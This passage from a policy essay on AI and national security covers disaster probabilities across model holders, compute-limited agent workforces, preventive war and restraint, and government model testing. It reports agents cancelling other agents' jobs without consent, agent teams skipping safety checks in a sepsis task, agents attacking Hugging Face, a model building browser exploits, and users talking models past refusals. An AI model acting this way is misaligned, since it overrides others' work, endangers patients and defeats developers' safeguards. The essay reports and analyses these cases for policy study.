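Suppose that each of n holders has the same probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. A holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. All n of them do so with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Holders | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
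|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

If each holder of an advanced AI system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, three holders will probably get through the year without one, but 300 almost certainly won't. For 300 holders to be as safe as three, each would have to be about a hundred times less likely to cause a disaster. This is the strongest argument for limiting the number of holders, but nobody knows the real probability, and the calculation is reliable only if the holders are alike, the risk stays constant and the failures are independent.

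Some holders are more dangerous than others. A doomsday cult, for example, is much more likely to start an epidemic than a hospital is. Suppose that 290 of the 300 holders each have a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the other ten each have a 10% chance. The chance of at least one disaster that year is then 66%. Stopping the ten reckless holders would cut it to about 3%, while stopping the 290 careful ones would leave it at 65%. On these numbers, a government gains far more by finding the few dangerous holders than by reducing the total number of holders. Finding them is possible when a company checks its customers' identities, but nobody keeps a list of the people who have downloaded an open-weight model.

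The risk also changes over time, because defenders learn from attacks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls conducted with the polling firm Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, despite the year's advances in AI hacking. This is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but these polls cannot measure the chance of a rare disaster.

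Repairing a software flaw can also help attackers for a few days or weeks before it makes users safer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users.

### When systems fail together

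Independence is the formula's least realistic assumption, because many holders use the same few models. Suppose 300 hospitals rely on one model, and each year there is a 1% chance that an unexpected input makes every copy fail. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then 1%, compared with 95% if each hospital had an independent 1% chance of failing. The average is three failures a year in both cases, but ten or more independent failures would occur in about one year in a thousand, while the shared flaw would disable all 300 hospitals in about one year in a hundred. If one hospital fails, a country can send its patients to others, but it can't do this if every hospital has failed.

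Copies of a model tend to make the same choice when they see the same thing. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, groups using a model called Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average. When each agent saw a different number, the average rose to 7.25, even though the agents overall made almost the same mix of requests. Groups using Google's Gemini improved from 5.50 to 7.25. Groups using Anthropic's Haiku didn't improve, because the agents chose the same option whatever number they saw.

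The experiment suggests that two holders of the same model will share some failures but not all. Different instructions and data may make their systems behave differently, but a flaw that appears whatever the instructions will affect both. Governments could reduce this risk by having essential services use several different models, although each additional model brings its own flaws.

Systems that run different models can still fail together if they depend on one another. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that in complex, tightly connected systems, failures combine in ways that nobody can foresee, and there is too little slack to correct them. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common as companies connect the agents to power, finance and supply networks.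 Each accident might cost millions or billions of dollars, well short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out the benefits of AI. Jackson recommends resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover, which a country can build without knowing which system will fail next.

### One failure that cannot be undone

The formula gives the chance of a disaster but not how bad it would be. A single holder with a 1% yearly chance of disaster is much less likely to cause one in a given year than a group of 300 such holders. If the single holder's disaster would be permanent, however, the chance over many years matters more, which is about 10% over ten years and 40% over fifty. Defenders would also have no second chance to apply what they had learned.

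Suppose the 300 holders cause three disasters a year on average, and each disaster costs $10 billion. The expected cost is then $30 billion a year. A single holder with a 1% yearly chance of causing a permanent catastrophe would have the same expected cost if the catastrophe counted as a loss of $3 trillion, about a tenth of what the American economy produces in a year. Most people would surely count permanent rule by a foreign power or an uncontrolled machine as a larger loss than that, so on these assumptions the single holder is the greater threat.

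The answer changes if small holders can also cause irreversible harm. A country can usually rebuild its networks after a cyberattack, but it cannot bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic. If even a few of the 300 could start one, spreading the technology would not protect against the worst outcome.

### One model as a workforce

A single model can also have the effect of many people. Mitre opened his Senate testimony by asking what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could match one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans, "at the touch of a button". He thought this could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

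In Mitre's example, one company holds one model that does the work of a million programmers. Attribution and shutdown are as simple as with any single system, because investigators know whom to ask and the company can turn the model off, but a defender still faces the equivalent of a million skilled attackers. The example also combines the dangers of one system and many, since a single bad decision by the company, or a single theft of its credentials, could turn the whole workforce against the same target.

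In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) uses a larger number. He asks readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state and must assess a "country of geniuses" that appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, with 50 million people all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, Amodei calls the situation clearly dangerous and imagines the report that a competent official would write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes his description of it as "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. In a later essay, Amodei wrote that such a country was likely if existing AI trends continued for only another year or two.

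An adviser would want to know the geniuses' motives as well as their number. Amodei allows that these motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. If the geniuses obey their owner, the adviser is dealing with one powerful company or state and can negotiate with it. If they share an aim that nobody gave them, there is still one adversary, but it may have no leader to talk to. If they disagree among themselves, a defender could perhaps get help from some of them against the others.

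Copies of one model share its flaws, unlike the people of a real country, so a trick that works on one copy may work on most of the 50 million.

### How many instances the chips allow

Every instance needs a share of a chip's processing power and memory, so computing capacity limits the size of such a workforce. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to do the work of about 7 million people, on tasks that AI could already perform. It started from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) that OpenAI's models produced each day. At the speed of human thought, that equalled the output of 80 million people working eight-hour days. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job, and a comparison based on software tasks gave 2.4 to 24 million. The estimate of 7 million is rough, since Epoch AI's overall range was 400,000 to 300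 million.

A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. They used forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component in short supply, to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They found enough capacity for tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Running day and night, these would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. These totals are worldwide, and delays in building data centres could postpone the use of some chips.

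Amodei's 50 million geniuses would therefore take up a large part of the world's computing capacity if each needed as much computing power as today's best models. Mitre's million programmers would need much less. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many coding agents a system can run at once at an acceptable speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips ran 57.5 agents, while an older H200 ran 1.4. At those rates, a million agents would need about 17,000 of the newer chips or 700,000 of the older ones, and more demanding models would need more. A small group with eight GB300s could run about 460 agents, enough to attack many targets but far fewer than Mitre's million.

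The limit is rising quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with those sold a year earlier. Their capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times, but their raw computing power only 2.6 times. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that in one check with a real model, the newest chips ran at about half the speed that Epoch AI's method predicted. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because the next generation of chips will bring a smaller improvement.

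No single holder has all of the world's AI computing power. Since 2022, 72% of it has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI also thinks that most of it probably does not go to frontier AI. Demand appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), so a company that wanted to run millions of agents for a hidden purpose might have to turn away paying customers, who could notice.

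In a threat assessment, chips are easier to measure than intentions. An intelligence service that knows which chips a rival has can roughly estimate the maximum number of AI instances the rival could run. But that number doesn't measure the rival's power. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that output on this scale had not yet fundamentally changed national power, either because AI was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right methods for using it.

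### Why teams can do worse than one agent

One reason is that agents often work badly together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers on the same job, with all the agents running on the same model. It repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's models, usually with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

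In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Teams usually caught a smaller share of cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 for Opus 4.7, and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

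The second task was to build a program that recommends news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A more capable model therefore does not reliably make a safer team, and a good result on one task does not guarantee one on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, so diffusion of responsibility is probably not the whole cause. Group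 chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator agent acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group meals or trips. The table shows how close Claude Opus 5 came to the best possible result when the team's agents could communicate.

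| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% |

In the group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent, but agents running on Opus 5 never did.

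These failures were often easy to correct. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, when agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. With the computing budget, adding an agent to lead the team helped at every size.

Neither study closely resembles a security threat. The agents did office work and had no enemy to fight. The largest clinic team had 52 members, while about 1,200 agents used the message board before and during the July 2026 breach. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams better represent one holder running many instances, while Paliskara and colleagues' better represent many users whose agents get in one another's way. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

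Poor teamwork would make a hostile workforce less dangerous, since a million instances that mostly stand idle can't do the work of a million programmers. But a competent attacker could add a leader and clear instructions, as the researchers did, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work without being told to. Defenders have more reason to worry about diffusion of responsibility. If a ministry assigns each agent one part of a network to guard, no agent may take responsibility for an intrusion that crosses several parts. The ministry could easily miss this problem if it tests a single agent before deploying hundreds, so it should test the whole team on the network it will defend.

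## Whether intentions matter when capability is great

A state cannot tell from the number of chips a rival has what the rival's leaders intend to do with them. Under Singer's formula, a heavily armed state that intends no harm poses no threat, but many defence planners distrust that conclusion when the capability is very great.

### Planning against capability or against intention

Those who plan against a rival's capability rather than its intentions argue that governments can hide their intentions, and that an election or a coup can change what a government intends. Their best-known source is the political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how a state that arms only to protect itself can frighten its neighbours, who arm in reply and frighten it in turn, though none of them wants a war. The danger is greatest when other states cannot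 tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because they then assume the worst and may decide to fight early rather than face a stronger opponent later.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that AI makes this dilemma worse. Satellites can photograph missiles, but much of the progress in AI lies in code, data and private computing clusters. Companies also lead the work, and their timetables and incentives differ from those of governments, so a rival may read a commercial decision as a hostile move by the state.

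The opposite position, that intentions also matter, is easiest to see with allies. British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but no American government treats them as a threat, while North Korea's smaller arsenal worries every administration. If capability alone mattered, the United States would worry more about Britain than about North Korea.

James Fearon's work suggests how a state might learn another's intentions even though governments lie. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when war is destructive and some settlement would leave both sides better off. Part of Fearon's answer is that each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve and has reason to misrepresent them, so what it says is weak evidence. A state can sometimes prove what it wants by accepting a loss or risk that a state with different aims would not accept,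 which political scientists call a costly signal.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why good information may not prevent a war. Suppose two states know everything about each other, including that one of them will soon be much stronger. The rising state may sincerely offer to keep the present settlement, but it cannot bind itself to do so once it is able to demand a better one. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now.

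### Why a rival might attack the leader

Patell and Guest apply these ideas to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026). They ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They call using the advantage this way "trampling", and they define "restraint" as a policy of having the power to trample but choosing not to.

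They do not claim that AI can give anyone such an advantage. A rival might attack merely because it believed the United States was about to get one, and might risk nuclear war to avoid being subjugated. They answer the objection that reassuring an adversary is a concession by arguing that the United States itself would benefit, since a preventive war with a near-equal would do the country great harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the peace stable, giving up some of its ability to win a war.

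Reassurance is hard because the rival has to judge a future United States that it cannot yet observe. Patell and Guest describe two difficulties. The power shift problem is that a rival may learn little from a country's current behaviour and incentives about how it would act once AI had made it far stronger. A $100 billion fine is a serious deterrent now but might be trivial to an economy that AI had made many times larger. The type shift problem is that the government's aims may change. In game theory, a player's "type" is its hidden characteristics, here how much it would want to trample. Standard models keep the type fixed, but real governments change their personnel, and the same officials may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Nobody has ever held that much power, so a rival has no precedent to judge by and may assume the worst.

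### What makes a promise believable

In their appendices, Patell and Guest model the problem as a game between a leader in AI and a rival. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not and assigns a probability, π, to the leader being restrained.

The leader moves first. It promises not to dominate the rival and accepts a penalty, m, that applies only if it breaks the promise. The rival then attacks or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. Each side loses c in a war. If an aggressive leader dominates the rival, the leader gains V_D and the rival loses V_B, which is larger than c.

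| What happens | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −c | −c |
| The rival waits and an aggressive leader tramples it | V_D − m | −V_B |
| The rival waits and a restrained leader tramples it | −m | −V_B |
| The rival waits and the leader holds back | 0 | 0 |

The last move determines the rest. A restrained leader gains nothing by trampling, so it has no reason to incur the penalty. An aggressive leader gets V_D − m if it tramples and 0 if it holds back, so it holds back only if:

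> m ≥ V_D

When the penalty is that large, the rival can safely wait, whichever kind of leader it faces. Fearon called this sort of signal "tying hands". If the penalty is smaller, an aggressive leader can make the same promise and break it after gaining the advantage.

The rival cannot tell from the promise which kind of leader made it, because both kinds would rather promise than be attacked. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive leader might fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will catch up and become dangerous. If it expects this to be at least as bad for it as a war now, and the penalty is at least V_D + c, it will refuse to promise, and the rival will learn that it is aggressive. This exception requires an even larger penalty and a leader that would rather be attacked at once than keep its word, so it is of little practical help.

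Spending money to show goodwill works even less well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war costs each side 20 and domination is worth 60 to an aggressive leader. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid being attacked, but an aggressive leader would pay up to 80, because avoiding the attack also preserves its chance of winning the 60. The aggressive leader can therefore match any sum the restrained one would spend. Costs due later fail as signals for the same reason if the leader must pay them regardless of how it behaves.

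A more promising option is a cost that the leader pays now and recovers by behaving well. For example, the United States could put assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. The deposit must still be worth at least V_D, but this does not depend on anyone being angry enough to punish a broken promise.

A damaged reputation may be a weak penalty for breaking a promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Other countries normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but a state that dominates them needs their cooperation less. Patell and Guest think the damage to America's reputation would still matter, since the country could instead use AI to prosper among willing partners, but they doubt it would be enough of a deterrent on its own.

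Patell and Guest suggest computer chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This avoids having to set a date for returning the deposit, after which the United States would be free to attack. The deposit could still be too small, because the richer AI makes the United States, the less any deposit is worth to it. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest accept that the United States would be very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

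### How much doubt is enough

If the penalty is smaller than V_D, both kinds of leader make the promise, so the rival learns nothing from it and has to rely on its original belief, π. The following calculation is not in *Demonstrating Restraint*, but it uses the paper's payoffs with invented numbers.

If the rival waits, it loses V_B with probability 1 − π. If it attacks, it loses c for certain. It therefore strikes if:

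> (1 − π)V_B > c

Suppose the rival would lose 100 units if the leader dominated it and 20 if it went to war, and let π be the probability it assigns to the leader having good intentions. Its expected loss from waiting is 100(1 − π), so it strikes whenever π is below 0.8. A rival that is 75% sure of the leader's good intentions therefore still attacks. But if it thinks there is only a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, its expected loss from waiting falls to 30(1 − π), and it strikes only if π is below one third.

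The attack may also fail. The table shows how far the rival's trust must fall before the rival attacks, assuming that a failed attack brings the same loss of 20 and leaves the danger unchanged.

| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Attack always works | Attack works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 80% | Below 60% |
| 30% | Below 33% | Never attacks |

In the bottom right-hand case, the rival waits even if it is certain that the leader is hostile. The leader's intentions make no difference there because attacking would harm the rival more than the danger the attack is likely to remove.

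Intentions matter more as the possible loss grows. If the rival would lose 1,000 instead of 100 by being dominated, and everything else is certain, it will wait only if it is at least 98% sure that the leader will show restraint. People who plan against capability are right that small doubts are enough to start a war when the stakes are this high. But the calculation also explains why states don't attack their allies, since the United States is surely more than 98% confident that Britain will not bomb it.

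The type shift problem makes trust harder to keep. Patell and Guest show that even a rival which is sure today's government is restrained will attack if the chance of that government turning aggressive exceeds c/V_B, or 20% on the original numbers. Smaller doubts can also add up. A rival that is 90% sure the present government is restrained, and sees a 15% chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive, is only 76.5% confident that the government will be restrained when it holds the advantage. It attacks because its confidence is below the 80% threshold.

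This result depends on a condition that the appendix does not state. If the penalty is at least V_D, a government that turns aggressive still loses by trampling, and the rival has no reason to worry about the change. The drift is dangerous only if the new leaders value domination at more than the old V_D, or if they find a way to escape the penalty. Both seem plausible for a state that has just become vastly more powerful.

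The calculation also counts against part of Kreps's argument. Kreps believes that uncertainty about capabilities, intentions and thresholds drives miscalculation more than capability does. On this account, the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI. In 2025, Kreps expected that period to last 15 to 30 years. Kreps thinks it would be safer to get through it quickly, with enough openness about tests and computing power for other governments to follow progress. AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction.

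In the example, however, uncertainty about capability prevents some attacks. A rival that trusts the leader 50% would wait if it saw a 30% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, but would attack if openness convinced it that the chance was 100%. Openness would calm it only if the evidence showed that the leader's capability was modest. Kreps also admits that governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that opens up may suffer if the other stays secretive. A shared forecast of a blockade's effects would not show whether the other side was planning one.

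### Guarantees that remove the option

A government could avoid the question of its future intentions by making itself unable to dominate others. Patell and Guest call such a step a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI systems that lack the skills needed to design wonder weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. It might instead build systems that have those skills but refuse to use them for trampling, even if the operator orders it.

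Developers cannot at present guarantee that a model lacks dangerous skills or that it will refuse to use them. Such skills can appear as a model becomes more capable in general, so developers would have to find and remove them. Users have often persuaded models to do what their developers trained them to refuse. A rival would also need proof that every system it knew about had the promised limits and that the United States had no secret system without them. Ruling out a secret system might require tracking much of the country's computing power.

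Even a model that refused all military work could help a civilian laboratory invent something that a military later turned into a weapon. The refusal would also have to carry over from one model to the next, because AI systems help to build their successors. Making a model's aims that permanent would alarm anyone worried about loss of control, since developers need to be able to correct a system whose aims turn out to be wrong.

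Limits on weapons might be easier to check than limits on general-purpose models. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can be used only for defence. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect the attack, and its owner would have reason to feed it false signs of one. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace only has to track its own location. But such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal.

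Another proposal would have a first strike automatically cut the power to the attacker's own military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, because under it United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A false alarm would do much more harm in the military case, and an enemy would have a strong reason to cause one.

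The measures the United States could take soon are weaker. AI companies already write specifications of how their models should behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and require the president to consult it before a first strike. Patell and Guest point out that the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An automated strike lasting an hour would not qualify. New rules for AI weapons might also convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

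These steps could still be worthwhile because the United States does not need a rival's complete trust. In the example with a 30% chance of a decisive advantage, raising the rival's confidence from 25% to 35% would be enough to prevent an attack. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise may not have to last forever either.

### How likely preventive war is

Experts disagree widely about how likely any state would be to attack. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end, because their theory of mutual assured AI malfunction assumes that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Patell and Guest put Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end.

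According to IAPS's account of the argument, mutual assured AI malfunction also depends on the United States backing down to avoid a world war. If China acts and the United States does not back down, the threat leads to the war it was supposed to prevent.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One likely reason is that a state that already has AGI may expect to win with fewer losses. In the game in *Demonstrating Restraint*, by contrast, the attacker is the state that is behind. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a promise not to trample should include a promise not to attack the AI projects of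 countries that are catching up.

Their framework, as Clark (2025) quotes it in *Import AI 430*, has four variables: how power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting, so leaders still weigh the rival's intentions even when they expect its capability to be enormous.

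The odds of an attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make officials more willing to attack, but few people would recommend keeping them ignorant. Making data centres harder to destroy avoids this dilemma, because it makes an attack less useful whatever the leaders believe.

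A related article by Burdette, Mueller and colleagues considers six ways AI might lead to war. As RAND summarises it, these include preventive attacks, easier aggression, and leaders who start a war to distract from upheaval at home. AI might also take military action that nobody intended, or give leaders bad or overly aggressive advice. The researchers think a major war is unlikely by any of these routes because leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight is a further check.

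In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, argues that states cannot credibly threaten sabotage, because neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which to attack, because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Mazarr thinks the doctrine is also based on a misreading of the Cold War, because it has each side constantly ready to attack first instead of ready to retaliate. Mazarr would rather the two countries promised not to strike each other's AI programmes and made their own societies more resilient in case the promise is broken.

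Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have answered critics by arguing that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks that states could deliberately build trust. The objection is fair, although their own results show how much it could take to build that trust.

The argument that a preventive attack is unlikely is stronger, mainly because attacking a nuclear power would be so dangerous. But that argument depends on what leaders believe, and some of their beliefs have changed since Burdette and colleagues wrote in 2025. In February 2026, Mazarr reported that Chinese experts saw the contest as gradual and did not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. By the end of the year, the director of the CIA had compared frontier models to nuclear weapons, President Trump had said that "whoever wins AI wins", and *Qiushi* had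 warned of an intelligence explosion. None of them called for an attack, but their statements are closer to the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider dangerous.

Covert sabotage is a more immediate concern than war. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, whose top priority for AI security work was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets.

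### Whether a company's intentions count

The game treats the United States as a single player, but private companies build its most capable models. A laboratory may intend its work for science or for paying customers, but a foreign army may disregard that intention. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by the American company Alphabet, built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. According to a 2025 study by Xiao, which Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. Xiao concluded that they saw private firms' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities".

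A rival state has some reason to treat a company's AI systems as available to its government, which can buy what the company makes or bring the company under closer control. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. But a rival can also overestimate how far a government controls its companies. An American promise of restraint would therefore have to cover what the government might obtain from private laboratories. A laboratory's own promise would not reassure a rival that thought the government could overrule it.

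The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows a government trying to do that. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

The government made the designation under two separate laws, and two courts have ruled differently on it. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a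 security risk.

The appeals court's reasoning resembles planning against capability. Anthropic could alter a model that the armed forces relied on, and by the court's reasoning this was a risk whether or not the company meant any harm. The California court looked at the government's intentions and found that officials had punished the company for what it said. Both rulings can stand because they answer different legal questions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and in mid-November the September ruling was still in force.

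The dispute complicates any plan to reassure rivals through the design of AI models. A model that refuses to help violate another country's sovereignty must sometimes refuse its own government, and the Pentagon has treated a supplier's influence over its models as a danger. The limits that Anthropic sought did not concern other countries' sovereignty, so the case is only weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a treaty. But a rival trying to estimate π has little other evidence, and it has now seen the American government refuse to let a company restrict the government's use of AI.

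## How governments measure capability and turn it into a threat judgement

Governments can often test what an AI system can do, but not what a rival intends. They have to start with a particular harm, such as taking over a company's network or helping a beginner grow a pathogen, because nobody can test a model for danger in general. Evaluators test the model on that harm and compare the result with a threshold. To turn the result into a threat judgement, officials also need to know who can obtain the model, what those people are likely to want, and how good the defences are.

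### Tests and thresholds

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers, such as a virology test, though it measures knowledge rather than practical skill.

Cyber exercises are closer to real attacks. Capture-the-flag challenges work much like ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking in July, and examine particular skills in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, where the model must chain many steps together as a real intruder would.

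Researchers can also run a trial to find out whether people do better with the model's help. They give two groups of beginners the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Suppose 10% succeed with a search engine alone and 15% with the model. The model has then raised the success rate by half, though most beginners still fail. These trials can take months, and the developer may release a better model before they finish.

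A threshold defines in advance which test results call for action. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Because the benchmark measures cyber capabilities, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

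A model can pass a capability threshold and still pose little threat, because the threat also depends on who can use the model and how vulnerable the targets are. Even the best hacking model is of little use to criminals if only banks and browser makers can run it. If many hospitals use old software, a mediocre model that anyone can download can do real damage.

### Who tests the models

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By May 2026 all five leading American laboratories had agreed to let it test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and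 its staff can test in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The companies take part voluntarily, and in May the centre still had no permanent basis in law.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as a research body rather than a regulator. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes it as far larger and more powerful than the American centre, which it calls a "bit player". The institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed governments in April 2026. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, its job was to find out whether the model's cyber capabilities were really a step change, not to assess Anthropic's motives. The institute therefore estimates the capability part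 of Singer's formula and leaves intent to others.

The June order made the NSA, an intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models count as covered. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence. The government has other powers, which it used that month to make Anthropic disable two models. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had disclosed neither the metrics nor a start date. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

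Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them, but there is less reason to hide the rules. Outsiders can examine ODNI's annual assessment but not the NSA's findings. The judgements the government does publish can be very short. On 3 December, the White House repeated its view that recent discoveries in cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That wording does not rule out a slower or narrower threat.

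China also tests models. In July 2025 the research institute CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and placed nine in its medium-risk category. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese documents, notes that most of the institute's reported results are anonymous. A foreign government can therefore learn that some Chinese models are risky, but usually not which ones.

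### Claude Mythos Preview

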